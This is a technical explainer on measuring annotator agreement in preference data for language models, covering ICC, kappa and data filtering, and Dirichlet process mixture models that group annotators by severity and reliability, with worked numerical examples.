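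Shared mistakes are a particular worry with AI judges. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) derived preferences from language models by measuring which of two answers was more predictable to each model. In most of the pairings they tested, the models agreed with each other at a weighted kappa above 0.8 (weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones). Their agreement with people was only moderate. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and today's AI judges are far more capable. But models that learned from much of the same text may still make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

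### Opposed camps cancel out

For matters of taste, there may be no single correct rating. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like blunt answers and the other half dislike them just as much. An answer whose bluntness is v gets a rating of v from the first camp and −v from the second, plus a random error. Let v have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across answers, and let the error have a variance of 0.1. Each annotator's ratings have a variance of 1.1. Ratings from two annotators in the same camp differ only by random error, so the ICC within each camp is 1/1.1, or 0.91.

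Now mix the camps, with a share p of annotators in the first. Two annotators picked at random belong to the same camp with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the covariance of their ratings is then 1. They belong to different camps with probability 2p(1 − p), and the covariance is then −1. The average covariance is:

p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

Dividing by the variance of a single rating gives the ICC for the whole population:

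ICC = (2p − 1)² / 1.1

| Split between the camps | ICC |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.00 |
| 60/40 | 0.04 |
| 70/30 | 0.15 |
| 80/20 | 0.33 |
| 90/10 | 0.58 |
| 100/0 | 0.91 |

With a 70/30 split, an answer's average rating is 0.7v − 0.3v, or 0.4v, so the item variance is 0.16. The annotator-by-item interaction variance is 0.84, which the ICC combines with the error variance of 0.1. A single population with no camps, an item variance of 0.16 and an error variance of 0.94 would have the same ICC. Its annotators would be very inconsistent, while those in the two camps report their preferences almost perfectly. Some statistical models also fail to distinguish the two situations.

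Averaging over more annotators makes the labels more reliable but does not resolve the disagreement between subgroups. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the average of 50 annotators from the 70/30 population. That average ranks the answers as the majority does, which is the reverse of what the other 30% want. With a 50/50 split, the two groups' ratings cancel, leaving only error.

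Small panels can even have a negative ICC. With two annotators from each camp, two pairs agree and four disagree, which gives an ICC of about −0.30.

Real camps are rarely exact opposites, and a milder split is harder to notice. If the camps are equal in size and their tastes correlate at 0.5, the ICC is 0.75/1.1, or 0.68. Koo and Li would call that moderate, and a developer would have little reason to suspect two camps.

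However, a negative index does not prove that annotators have opposite tastes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Even so, the two-way agreement ICC for a single rating ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales. It was lowest for "boundaries" (how clearly the reply acknowledged a chatbot's limits), where Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues infer that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low.

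Differences in severity seem to be a simpler explanation for the negative alpha. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while another spread their ratings over 3, 4 and 5. A person who gives nearly every reply the same score is not ranking the replies in reverse. Alpha counts a constant gap in severity as disagreement, and a large gap can make it negative. The two-way ICC, which estimates severity separately, was slightly above zero, so on average the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together, but only weakly.

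Follow-up interviews uncovered a real difference of opinion. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement could not resolve such disagreements. A rubric that specified whether the reminder was required would probably have brought the scores much closer together, but only because its author would have decided the question for both psychiatrists.

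### Agreement in preference data

Many developers assume that people compare answers more reliably than they rate them. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies, judged by two annotators from a group of 33 graduate students. The annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better reply and said how much better it was. The instructions left "quality" undefined so that annotators could interpret it for themselves.

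| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

For the last two rows, Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out a preference from each student's two ratings. Neither format was clearly better. The kappas in the first row are hard to compare because one measures agreement on the quality of single replies and the other measures agreement on the difference in quality between two replies to the same conversation. Quality and difference in quality may vary by different amounts.

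When the same student judged the same item in both formats, the preferences matched 60% of the time. The students also tended to disagree about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least 3 points apart, and the overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items, which seems too strong. With two students per item, a large gap is partly due to chance, so the overlap would be far from complete even if the same items were difficult in both formats. About 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons were ambiguous, and if these had fallen on items at random, the overlap would have been about 0.11.

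Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that removing the ambiguous items raised the kappas for the scores to 0.70 and 0.72, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But removing the items on which people disagree most raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are good.

Some widely used datasets have high agreement partly because of this kind of filtering. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control. The team collected up to five annotations per answer, kept the three that agreed most, and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. In total, it excluded about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports kappas above 0.8 and attributes them partly to removing outlying annotations and samples with high disagreement.

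Suppose five annotators choose between A and B by tossing coins. At least three must land the same way, so keeping the three annotations that agree most produces unanimous labels for every pair and a kappa of 1. The effect is weaker for scores on a five-point scale, and the HelpSteer2 team surely removed some careless work too. But we can't tell from the rise in kappa how much of the improvement was real, and the same rule would remove the opinions of a consistent minority. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

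Forcing annotators to pick a winner can also create disagreement between people who would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, which a label naming one winner would hide. Some questions have more than one defensible answer, such as the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

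The 79% is weaker evidence of differing perspectives than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The evidence that participants had good reasons for accepting different answers is therefore their written explanations, which Chua and colleagues also collected.

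### Which disagreement to keep

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should preserve what they call human label variation, meaning legitimate disagreement between annotators. Researchers first treated this variation as noise and later as a signal that could improve a model's performance. Xu, Santosh and Plank want them to treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the variety of human values. In one of their examples, two annotators compare answers to a request for recipes for five blue cocktails. One annotator prefers the answer that goes straight to the recipes, and the other prefers the answer that begins with a friendly introduction. Neither is mistaken, and a single label would erase one of their preferences.

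Their proposals mostly concern how to collect and publish data. Developers should recruit annotators who reflect the target population, gather ratings as well as comparisons, and release each annotator's labels. A system that has to reach one decision could record the arguments against it, as courts publish dissenting opinions.

Some disagreement is error, even on subjective tasks. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and small pilot studies to find out whether annotators disagree because the instructions are unclear or because the task depends on personal judgement. Harvey and colleagues add that retraining annotators may help if they ignored the instructions, but not if the instructions were ambiguous or the item lacked the necessary information. They cite research on annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay many annotators, although the task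 itself was the more likely cause of the disagreement.

Xu, Santosh and Plank treat misread instructions and wrong clicks as errors and exclude them from their definition of label variation. They cite an estimate that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They concede that no one can yet reliably tell which disagreements are errors, and that asking annotators to explain their choices helps but does not settle every case.

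This uncertainty about how much disagreement is due to error is a good reason to release individual labels. A developer who has them can average them later or remove any that turn out to be mistakes, but nobody can recover individual labels from an average. HelpSteer2 now includes the individual annotations behind its average scores.

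## How a Dirichlet process mixture groups annotators and items

With individual labels, a developer can look for subgroups of annotators. Most rating models use a single normal distribution for severity, which can hide these subgroups. Mignemi and colleagues point out that a large variance in teachers' marks can come from either a strict group and a lenient group, each with little variation inside it, or a single group with a lot of variation.

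Suppose half of a company's annotators have severities near −2 and the other half near +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half. The overall variance is 4.25, so the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.06. Under that distribution, 37% of annotators would be within a point of zero, but the true share is about 2%.

Assuming a normal distribution also makes estimates for individual annotators less accurate. Suppose single ratings scatter around an annotator's usual level with a standard deviation of 2, and a new annotator's first four ratings average 1 point below what others gave the same answers. A normal prior gives an estimated severity of −0.8, which hardly any annotator has. If the prior instead consists of the two camps, the new annotator has a 96% chance of belonging to the harsh camp, and the estimate is −1.7.

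A mixture of two normal distributions would work well here, but only if the developer knew that there were two camps. Otherwise the developer would have to fit models with different numbers of components and compare them. A Dirichlet process avoids this comparison by giving a prior probability to every possible way of dividing the annotators into groups.

### The Pólya urn

The process can be described as placing annotators in groups one at a time. If n annotators already have groups, the next one joins a group of size r with probability r/(n + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(n + α), where α is the *concentration parameter*. This rule is called a Pólya urn, after a scheme in which someone draws a coloured ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour, so common colours tend to become more common.

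This example sets α = 1 and leaves out the ratings for now. Ana comes first and starts a group. Ben joins her or starts his own group, each with probability 1/2. If they are together, Carla joins them with probability 2/3 and starts a new group with probability 1/3. If they are apart, she joins Ana, joins Ben or starts a new group, each with probability 1/3.

| Grouping | Calculation | Probability |
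|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1/2 × 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Ana and Ben together, Carla apart | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Ana and Carla together, Ben apart | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Ben and Carla together, Ana apart | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| All three apart | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 |

The three groupings that put two annotators together and the third alone are equally likely, even though the annotators arrived in a particular order. For any number of annotators, the order of arrival does not affect the probability of a grouping.

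A new annotator is most likely to join a large group. If α is 1 and 100 annotators are in groups of 70, 29 and 1, the next one joins the largest group with probability 0.69 and starts a new group with probability 0.01. The number of groups therefore grows slowly. For 100 annotators, the expected number of groups is 1.5 if α is 0.1, 5.2 if α is 1, and 24 if α is 10. These are prior expectations, and the ratings can override them.

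### The base measure

A new group also needs its own parameters, such as an average severity. The model draws them from the *base measure*, a distribution representing the analyst's guess about plausible values. For severity, it might be a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

The name of the process comes from its formal definition. A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution whose draws are themselves probability distributions. Let G be one such draw, let G₀ be the base measure, and cut the range of possible values into k intervals, B₁ to Bₖ. The probabilities that G gives to the intervals follow a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution for a set of shares that add up to 1:

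(G(B₁), …, G(Bₖ)) ~ Dirichlet(αG₀(B₁), …, αG₀(Bₖ))

If the base measure puts half its probability below zero, then on average G does too, whatever the concentration α. But the share varies between draws of G, with a standard deviation of 0.35 if α is 1 and 0.05 if α is 100. G stays close to the base measure when α is high and puts most of its probability on a few values when α is low.

Mignemi and Manolopoulou note that a wider base measure makes annotators more likely to be put in the same group. With a wide base measure, a new group's parameters could take many values, most of which would fit the next annotator badly. The annotator is therefore more likely to join an existing group that fits tolerably well.

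### Breaking a stick

The urn places individual annotators. Stick-breaking, a construction that Jayaram Sethuraman published in 1994, describes the same process through the share of the whole population in each component. Start with a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction, V₁. That piece is the weight of the first component. Then break off a fraction V₂ of what is left for the second component, and carry on in the same way:

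weight of component k = Vₖ × (1 − V₁) × (1 − V₂) × … × (1 − Vₖ₋₁)

If the first three components take fractions 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 of the remaining weight, their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.06, which leaves 0.14 for all later components. Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution, whose mean is 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the first three weights average 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With α = 9, they average 0.10, 0.09 and 0.081, so the population is spread over many small components. The model has infinitely many components, but 100 annotators can occupy at most 100 of them and usually occupy far fewer.

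A draw from a Dirichlet process is a distribution that puts all its probability on separate points. In a Dirichlet process mixture, each point gives the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the severities of a group's members come from that distribution. Members of a group therefore have similar but not identical severities. If the points were themselves severities, everyone in a group would be exactly equally harsh.

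### The model of Mignemi and Manolopoulou

Mignemi and Manolopoulou designed their model for data in which a few annotators rate each item and each annotator rates only some of the items, as in most large labelling projects. It starts from this sum:

rating = item score + severity + residual

The item score is the overall mean plus the item effect. The residual averages zero, but its variance differs between annotators because some are more erratic than others.

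One Dirichlet process groups the items. Each item's score comes from a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from the process. The process produces the same values repeatedly, so many items share a mean and variance, and those items form a component. For example, a set of chatbot answers might have one component of poor answers and another of good ones.

A separate Dirichlet process applies to the annotators, and each of its components has four parameters:

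- the average severity of its members
- the variance of their severities
- their average reliability
- a shape parameter for how closely their reliabilities gather around that average

Reliability here belongs to a person rather than to a set of labels. It is 1 divided by the variance of the annotator's residuals, so a residual variance of 4 means a reliability of 0.25. (Since the residual includes stable tastes, someone with unusual but consistent tastes would have a low reliability.)

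Mignemi and Manolopoulou tested the model on artificial populations. In one of them, ratings ran from 1 to 100. Half of the annotators belonged to a harsh component with an average severity of −5, a severity variance of 10 and an average reliability of 0.1. The other half belonged to a lenient component with an average severity of +5, a severity variance of 5 and an average reliability of 0.2. The total variance in severity was therefore 32.5, of which 25 came from the gap between the components and 7.5 from differences within them. The items also formed two components, with 70% of scores centred on 39 and 30% on 75.6.

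The two processes are independent, so the model can find harsh annotators and poor answers, but it has no term for a group of annotators who particularly like one group of answers.

Both concentration parameters have gamma priors with a mean of 1 and are estimated from the ratings, so the analyst doesn't have to fix them. The base measures also have priors. On a scale from 1 to 100, the prior for the centre of the item scores has a mean of 50, and the prior for the centre of the severities has a mean of zero.

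### Why severities must average zero

The annotators' severities and the items' scores are not identifiable in the model as it stands. If we add 3 points to every severity and subtract 3 points from every score, all the predicted ratings stay the same, so we couldn't distinguish the two versions with any amount of data.

In models with a single normal distribution, setting its mean to zero avoids the problem. This doesn't work directly for a Dirichlet process mixture, because the average severity depends on the random weights and means of all the components. Mignemi and Manolopoulou leave the average free while fitting the model and correct each draw afterwards. Suppose that in one draw, 60% of annotators belong to a component centred on −1 and 40% to a component centred on +4. The average severity is then +1. Subtracting it moves the components to −2 and +3, and adding 1 to every item score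 keeps the predictions unchanged. They call this "semi-centred" because it fixes the average but not the spread.

Severity is therefore relative to the other annotators. If everyone a company hires is 2 points too harsh, the model will estimate an average severity of zero and item scores that are 2 points too low. The ranking of the answers would not change, but a rule such as "keep every answer that scores at least 7" would discard too many.

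Centring isn't enough if the annotators have no items in common, because what looks like a difference in severity could be a difference between the items they received. There has also been doubt about whether the parameters of related Dirichlet process models for test answers are identifiable. Mignemi and Manolopoulou cite a 2024 proof by Pan and colleagues that they are, at least for models such as the simplest one, in which questions differ only in difficulty.

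### Fitting the model with a Gibbs sampler

The posterior for all these unknowns has no simple formula, so Mignemi and Manolopoulou draw samples from it with a *blocked Gibbs sampler*, which updates one block of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. They limit each stick to 25 pieces because a computer can't store infinitely many components, and the last component gets whatever is left of the stick.

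Each round goes roughly as follows. The steps for handling components come from Mignemi and colleagues, who describe them for a simpler model with only one Dirichlet process.

1. Draw a score for each item. Its distribution is centred on a weighted average of the component's mean and the item's ratings, after subtracting each annotator's severity. Ratings from more reliable annotators get more weight.
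2. Draw a severity and a reliability for each annotator, based on that person's ratings and component.
3. Allocate every item and every annotator to a component at random. The probability of each component is proportional to its weight multiplied by how well its parameters fit.
4. Draw new parameters for each component, based on its current members. If a component is empty, draw them from the base measure.
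5. Draw new stick fractions. If component k has a members and all later components together have b, the fraction comes from a Beta(1 + a, α + b) distribution.
6. Draw new values for the concentration parameters and the base measures, then return to the first step.

To see how allocation works, suppose an annotator's current severity is −1 and there are three components:

| Component | Weight | Mean severity | Standard deviation | Weight × fit | Probability |
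|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.61 |
| Lenient | 0.3 | +2 | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Broad | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.39 |

The fit is the height of the component's normal curve at −1. (The full model would also include how well each component fits the annotator's reliability.) The annotator will probably join the harsh component this round but could easily join the broad one in the next.

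The number of groups changes as the sampler runs. The sampler keeps drawing new parameters for empty components from the base measure. If these happen to fit a few annotators whom the existing groups fit badly, the sampler can assign those annotators to an empty component, forming a new group. A group disappears when the sampler moves its last member to another group.

With a reasonable number of annotators, their allocations outweigh the prior on the stick-breaking fractions. If 60 out of 100 annotators are in the first component and α is 1, its new fraction comes from a Beta(61, 41) distribution, which has a mean of 0.60, compared with a prior mean of 0.50.

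Most of these steps draw from standard distributions. For the shape parameters, such as the one for the spread of reliabilities, the algorithm draws from an approximation instead. The approximation is a gamma distribution whose log density has the same slope and curvature as the true log density near its mean.

Mignemi and Manolopoulou run 80,000 rounds. They discard the first 20,000, which may still depend on the starting values, and keep every 60th round after that to save memory. This leaves 1,000 draws.

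Capping the model at 25 components could matter for items, although the data occupied far fewer. At a concentration of 4, about the estimate for the students in the essay data, the last component has an average prior weight of only 0.5%. This rises to 8% at a concentration of 9, near the top of the plausible range for those students. The cap is less of a concern for annotators, whose estimated concentration was about 2.

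### From 1,000 draws to one grouping

Each draw divides the annotators into components, and the division usually differs from draw to draw. Averaging the component numbers would be meaningless, because component 3 in one draw may contain the people who were in component 7 in another. But in any draw, two annotators are either in the same component or not, so the *similarity matrix* lists, for every pair, the share of draws in which they are together.

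Suppose that Ana, Ben, Carla and a fourth annotator, Dan, are grouped in three different ways across the draws:

| Grouping | Share of draws | Average distance from the draws |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben; Carla and Dan | 50% | 0.4 |
| All four together | 30% | 0.8 |
| Ana and Ben; Carla; Dan | 20% | 0.7 |

Ana and Ben are in the same group in every draw, so their similarity is 1. Carla and Dan have a similarity of 0.8. Every other pair, such as Ana and Carla, has a similarity of 0.3, because the two are in the same group only when all four annotators are.

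To choose one grouping, Mignemi and Manolopoulou look for the one with the smallest average distance from the draws. They measure distance by the *variation of information*:

distance between groupings X and Y = H(X) + H(Y) − 2 × I(X, Y)

H is the entropy of a grouping, the average information needed to identify a randomly chosen annotator's group. It is 1 bit for two equal groups and 0 if everyone is in one group. I is the information the two groupings share. The distance is therefore the information about each grouping that the other doesn't provide.

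In the example, the grouping with two pairs is 1 bit away from the grouping that puts all the annotators together, and 0.5 bits away from the one that also separates Carla and Dan. Its average distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, the lowest in the table. With many annotators, comparing every candidate with every draw would be slow, so the usual software minimises an approximation that needs only the similarity matrix.

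The chosen grouping does not show how uncertain the model is, so it is better to report the similarity matrix as well. A developer who saw only the two pairs would not know that the model gives a 30% probability to there being no division.

### Coarse ratings

So far, ratings could take any value, but many annotators choose from a few ordered categories. For such data, Mignemi and Manolopoulou assume that each annotator has a precise rating in mind and that the recorded category shows only which interval it falls in. The intervals lie between cutoffs, which are the same for all annotators. The probability of a category is:

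P(category) = Φ((upper cutoff − score − severity) / s) − Φ((lower cutoff − score − severity) / s)

Here s is the standard deviation of the annotator's residuals, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

They tried this version on essay marks from 0 to 50, which they had deliberately reduced to four categories with cutoffs at 20, 30 and 40. If an essay's score is 29 and s is 4, an annotator of average severity would put it in the second category with probability 0.59 and the third with probability 0.40. For an annotator with a severity of −3, these probabilities are 0.77 and 0.16.

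The analyst can't determine the units of the underlying scale from the categories alone, so they must fix two of the cutoffs and centre the item scores. Four categories have three cutoffs, which leaves only the middle one to estimate. In the essay data the estimate was 29.7, close to the true value of 30. The assumption that categories are intervals of an underlying scale is easier to defend for these essays, where it was true and the scale was known, than for labels such as "acceptable" and "good".

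With only two categories, the data can't identify the annotators' reliabilities, so the analyst has to assume that everyone is equally reliable. The model therefore loses much of its flexibility on the most common kind of preference data, a choice between answers A and B. Mignemi and Manolopoulou also warn that scores from coarse ratings may not be accurate enough for grading or selection if each item has very few annotators.

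### Few annotators, or one per item

A handful of annotators can't show much about the population they came from. For small groups like this, Mignemi and Manolopoulou offer a *semiparametric* version that keeps the Dirichlet process for items but uses a single component for annotators, with normally distributed severities. This would suit a study like the one with three psychiatrists, which has too few annotators to sort into groups. The reverse is also possible, with a single component for items and a Dirichlet process for annotators.

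Some datasets have several ratings per item but no record of who gave them. The model then has no severity term, and the second Dirichlet process applies to the errors of individual ratings. The model can detect distinct clusters of errors, but not which annotators produced them.

The opposite problem arises when the annotators are known but each item has only one annotator. Mignemi and colleagues designed their earlier model for this case. It puts a Dirichlet process mixture on the annotators' effects and can adjust for recorded characteristics of the items. It could sort PRISM's participants into harsh and lenient groups, but only by assuming that they received answers of similar quality. Otherwise, a participant whose questions were hard for chatbots would look harsh.

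### The Pitman-Yor alternative

In a Dirichlet process, the number of groups grows with the logarithm of the number of annotators, so going from 100 annotators to 10,000 roughly doubles the number of groups. This growth may be too slow if the population contains a few large groups and many people with unusual habits.

The Pitman-Yor process has an extra parameter, the discount d, between 0 and 1. In its urn, each existing group of size r has weight r − d instead of r, and the weight taken from the groups is added to the weight for starting a new one. Suppose 100 annotators are in five groups and α is 1. The next annotator starts a new group with probability 1/101, or 1%, under a Dirichlet process, and (1 + 5 × 0.5)/101, or 3.5%, under a Pitman-Yor process with a discount of 0.5. This discount hardly affects a group of 70 but halves the weight of a group of one, so small groups tend to stay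 small. With a discount of 0.5, the number of groups grows with the square root of the number of annotators, so going from 100 to 10,000 annotators multiplies the number of groups by about ten.

Mignemi and Manolopoulou suggest this process for schools that want to identify a few large groups of students at similar levels and individual students who need one-to-one teaching. It also has a stick-breaking form, so the centring and the intraclass correlations work as before.

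### Limits of the model

One of the limits Mignemi and Manolopoulou list is that the model only adds an annotator's effect to the item's score, so it assumes that all annotators distinguish equally sharply between good and bad items. Suppose one annotator rates a weak answer 1 and a strong answer 9, while another rates them 4 and 6. Both average 5, so they are equally severe. The answers' average ratings are 2.5 and 7.5, and each annotator misses both by 1.5 points. The model counts these gaps as residuals, even if both annotators would give the same ratings again. Multiplying the item score by a number specific to each annotator could fix this.

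Within a component, the model also assumes that severity and reliability are independent and that an annotator's reliability is unrelated to how many items they rate. Both assumptions could fail in paid labelling, where someone who rushes through hundreds of answers may become more erratic and more lenient.

Computing time is another limit. On a high-end laptop processor, the full model took 355 minutes for 700 essays with two marks each, compared with 300 minutes for the semiparametric version and 180 for a model with normal distributions throughout. If time grew in proportion to the number of ratings, the full model would take about a week for 40,000 ratings. Mignemi and Manolopoulou recommend the normal model to users who need scores quickly and aren't interested in subgroups. Their R package, RatersBNP, fits their models. *Psychometrika* published an erratum to their paper in December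 2025, which is worth checking for anyone writing their own version.

### Forerunners and a recent relative

Earlier researchers applied Dirichlet processes to other parts of a rating. Hill and Slate (2014), in *A semi-parametric Bayesian model of inter- and intra-examiner agreement*, studied three dental hygienists and an experienced periodontist who measured gum pocket depth in nine people. Each hygienist had a separate Dirichlet process for their bias at each site in the mouth. The model therefore grouped sites rather than examiners, so it could detect a hygienist who measured deep pockets as too shallow but was accurate elsewhere. Such a pattern is an annotator-by-item interaction, which Mignemi and Manolopoulou's model leaves out.

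Hill and Slate could estimate it because they assumed that the periodontist's measurements were unbiased. They found signs that the biases were harder to identify where two hygienists had measured a site without the periodontist. Preference data rarely have such a standard, and there may be none for matters of taste.

Their test of the model was also limited. In one simulated dataset, the model found the right number of main groups of sites for all three hygienists. But they had chosen the concentration parameter, 8, from twelve candidates partly because it recovered the known groups in simulated data. For the final grouping, they chose the draw closest to the similarity matrix in squared difference. The same rule would choose the two pairs in the example of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan. Fitting the model took about 24 hours, and finding the groups took another 10 hours per hygienist.

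*Dependent Dirichlet Process Rating Model (DDP-RM)* (Fujimoto and Karabatsos, 2013) presents a model that groups respondents by their cutoffs between rating categories. Two people may hold the same opinion but differ in how strongly they must feel before they tick "agree". The model uses a *dependent* Dirichlet process, in which the component weights can change with known characteristics of the people or the questions, so respondents may divide into two groups on one question and form a single group on another. Mignemi and Manolopoulou's version for coarse ratings, by contrast, uses the same cutoffs for everyone.

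To demonstrate the model, Fujimoto and Karabatsos simulated 3,000 people answering ten questions. Two hidden groups of nearly equal size had different cutoffs on the tenth question only. For the fifth question, the model correctly produced a single set of cutoffs, close to the true values. Fujimoto and Karabatsos made the task easier than it would be with real data by allowing cutoffs to vary between people only on the fifth and tenth questions.

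A recent model groups annotators by which items they single out. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people judge whether each of 3,000 social media comments about immigration was racist. One person labeled 379 comments racist and another labeled 1,575. The model uses a Dirichlet process to assign each annotator to one of several scales of racism, and every comment has a separate score on each scale. Annotators who share a scale can still differ in how readily they apply the label and how sharply they distinguish between comments, so the model drops the assumption of equal discrimination.

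Cucco and colleagues found two groups, whose scales correlated at 0.60. The groups therefore tended to rank the comments in a similar order, but with many exceptions. The model predicted the labels much better when it allowed the scales to correlate, which is good evidence that the groups' views of racism overlap. But with only ten annotators, it is hard to know whether a larger sample would divide in the same way.

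## Agreement and polarization indices from the mixture model, and their results

A fitted mixture can be used to measure agreement and polarization as well as to divide annotators into groups. Mignemi and Manolopoulou use theirs to calculate an intraclass correlation that allows for subgroups. Mignemi and colleagues use their earlier, simpler model to measure how sharply annotators are divided.

### An intraclass correlation for mixtures

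The formula looks like the usual ICC for agreement:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + severity variance + mean residual variance)

In a model with normal distributions throughout, the item and severity variances are single parameters. In a mixture, they depend on the weights, means and variances of all the components:

variance = sum of [weight × (component variance + component mean²)] − overall mean²

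The variance of a mixture is the average variance inside its components plus the variance between their means. In the artificial population with two components of items and two of annotators, 70% of item scores have a mean of 39 and a variance of 50, and 30% have a mean of 75.6 and a variance of 30. The average variance inside the item components is 44 and the variance between their means is 281, so the item variance is 325. The same formula gives a severity variance of 32.5.

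Calculating the residual variance takes an extra step because the model describes annotators by their reliability, which is 1 divided by their residual variance. The harsh annotators' reliability averages 0.1, but their residual variance averages 11.1 rather than 10, because the unreliable ones raise the average more than the reliable ones lower it. A few annotators with a reliability near zero could make the average infinite, which Mignemi and Manolopoulou prevent by adding 1 to the shape parameter of the reliability distribution. The lenient annotators' residual variance averages 5.6, so the overall mean is 8.3 and the ICC is 325/(325 + 32.5 + 8.3), or 0.89.

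Calculating the ICC for every draw from the sampler gives its posterior distribution, and from that a credible interval. If the model is right, this interval contains the true ICC with a stated probability.

### Why it is a lower bound

When annotators differ in reliability, some pairs correlate more closely than others. If two annotators have residual variances s₁ and s₂, and T is the item variance plus the severity variance, their ratings correlate at:

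correlation = item variance / √((T + s₁)(T + s₂))

Averaging this correlation over all pairs would be slow, because 100 annotators, for example, form 4,950 pairs, and every correlation would have to be calculated for every draw. The ICC above instead replaces s₁ and s₂ with the mean residual variance, and Mignemi and Manolopoulou prove that the result is never higher than the average correlation.

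The proof uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) is at least the function's value at the average. The proof applies this to the function 1/√(T + s). Because the two annotators' residual variances are independent, the average correlation is the item variance times the square of the average of 1/√(T + s). By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least 1/√(T + mean s). Squaring this bound and multiplying by the item variance gives the ICC formula as a lower bound on the average correlation. Mignemi and Manolopoulou's own proof covers the simpler case in which both annotators have the same residual variance.

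Suppose the item variance is 4 and the severity variance is 1. Half of the annotators are steady, with a residual variance of 1, and half are erratic, with a residual variance of 5. The mean residual variance is 3, so the ICC is 4/(4 + 1 + 3), or 0.50. The ratings of two steady annotators correlate at 0.67, those of two erratic annotators at 0.40, and those of a mixed pair at 0.52. The average correlation over random pairs is 0.525, slightly above the ICC.

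The bound applies only to the average, and two erratic annotators fall well below it. If a developer draws a new random pair of annotators for each item and pools all the ratings, the correlation is exactly 0.50, because the variance of the pooled ratings includes the mean residual variance. The usual ICC is therefore no higher than the reported figure, even though that figure is a lower bound on the average.

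### ICCs for subgroups

To calculate an ICC for one subgroup, the analyst replaces the overall variances with those of a single component. Mignemi and Manolopoulou mention this option but concentrate on the figure for the whole population. In the artificial population, the results would be:

| Annotators | Items | Item variance | Severity variance | Mean residual variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
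| All | All | 325 | 32.5 | 8.3 | 0.89 |
| Harsh | All | 325 | 10 | 11.1 | 0.94 |
| Lenient | All | 325 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.97 |
| All | Low-scoring | 50 | 32.5 | 8.3 | 0.55 |
| All | High-scoring | 30 | 32.5 | 8.3 | 0.42 |

The ICC is higher within each camp because the gap in severity between the camps no longer counts as error. It is lower within each group of items because similar items are harder to tell apart, as with the funded grant proposals.

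None of these figures can show whether two groups of annotators want different things, because the model's residual includes even consistent differences in taste.

### Lambda, an index of polarization

The ICC depends on how much severity varies, but not on the shape of its distribution, so it can't distinguish two tight camps from one widely spread group. For this purpose, Mignemi and colleagues propose an index called lambda:

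λ = ln(average density at the peaks / average density at the lowest points between them)

The density is the height of the fitted severity distribution. At each draw, the software calculates the density at closely spaced points, finds the peaks and low points, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of their heights. If the distribution has only one peak, λ is defined as zero. A λ of 0.81 means the peaks are on average 2.25 times as high as the low points, and a λ of 2.55 means they are about 13 times as high.

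Counting peaks has an advantage over counting components because a mixture may use several overlapping components to describe one group. To see how the index behaves, Mignemi and colleagues drew 500 values from each of eight Dirichlet process mixtures. λ was 27.95 with a concentration of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 inside each component. It was much lower, at 0.49, with a concentration of 20 and a variance of 1.5, where the components overlapped much more.

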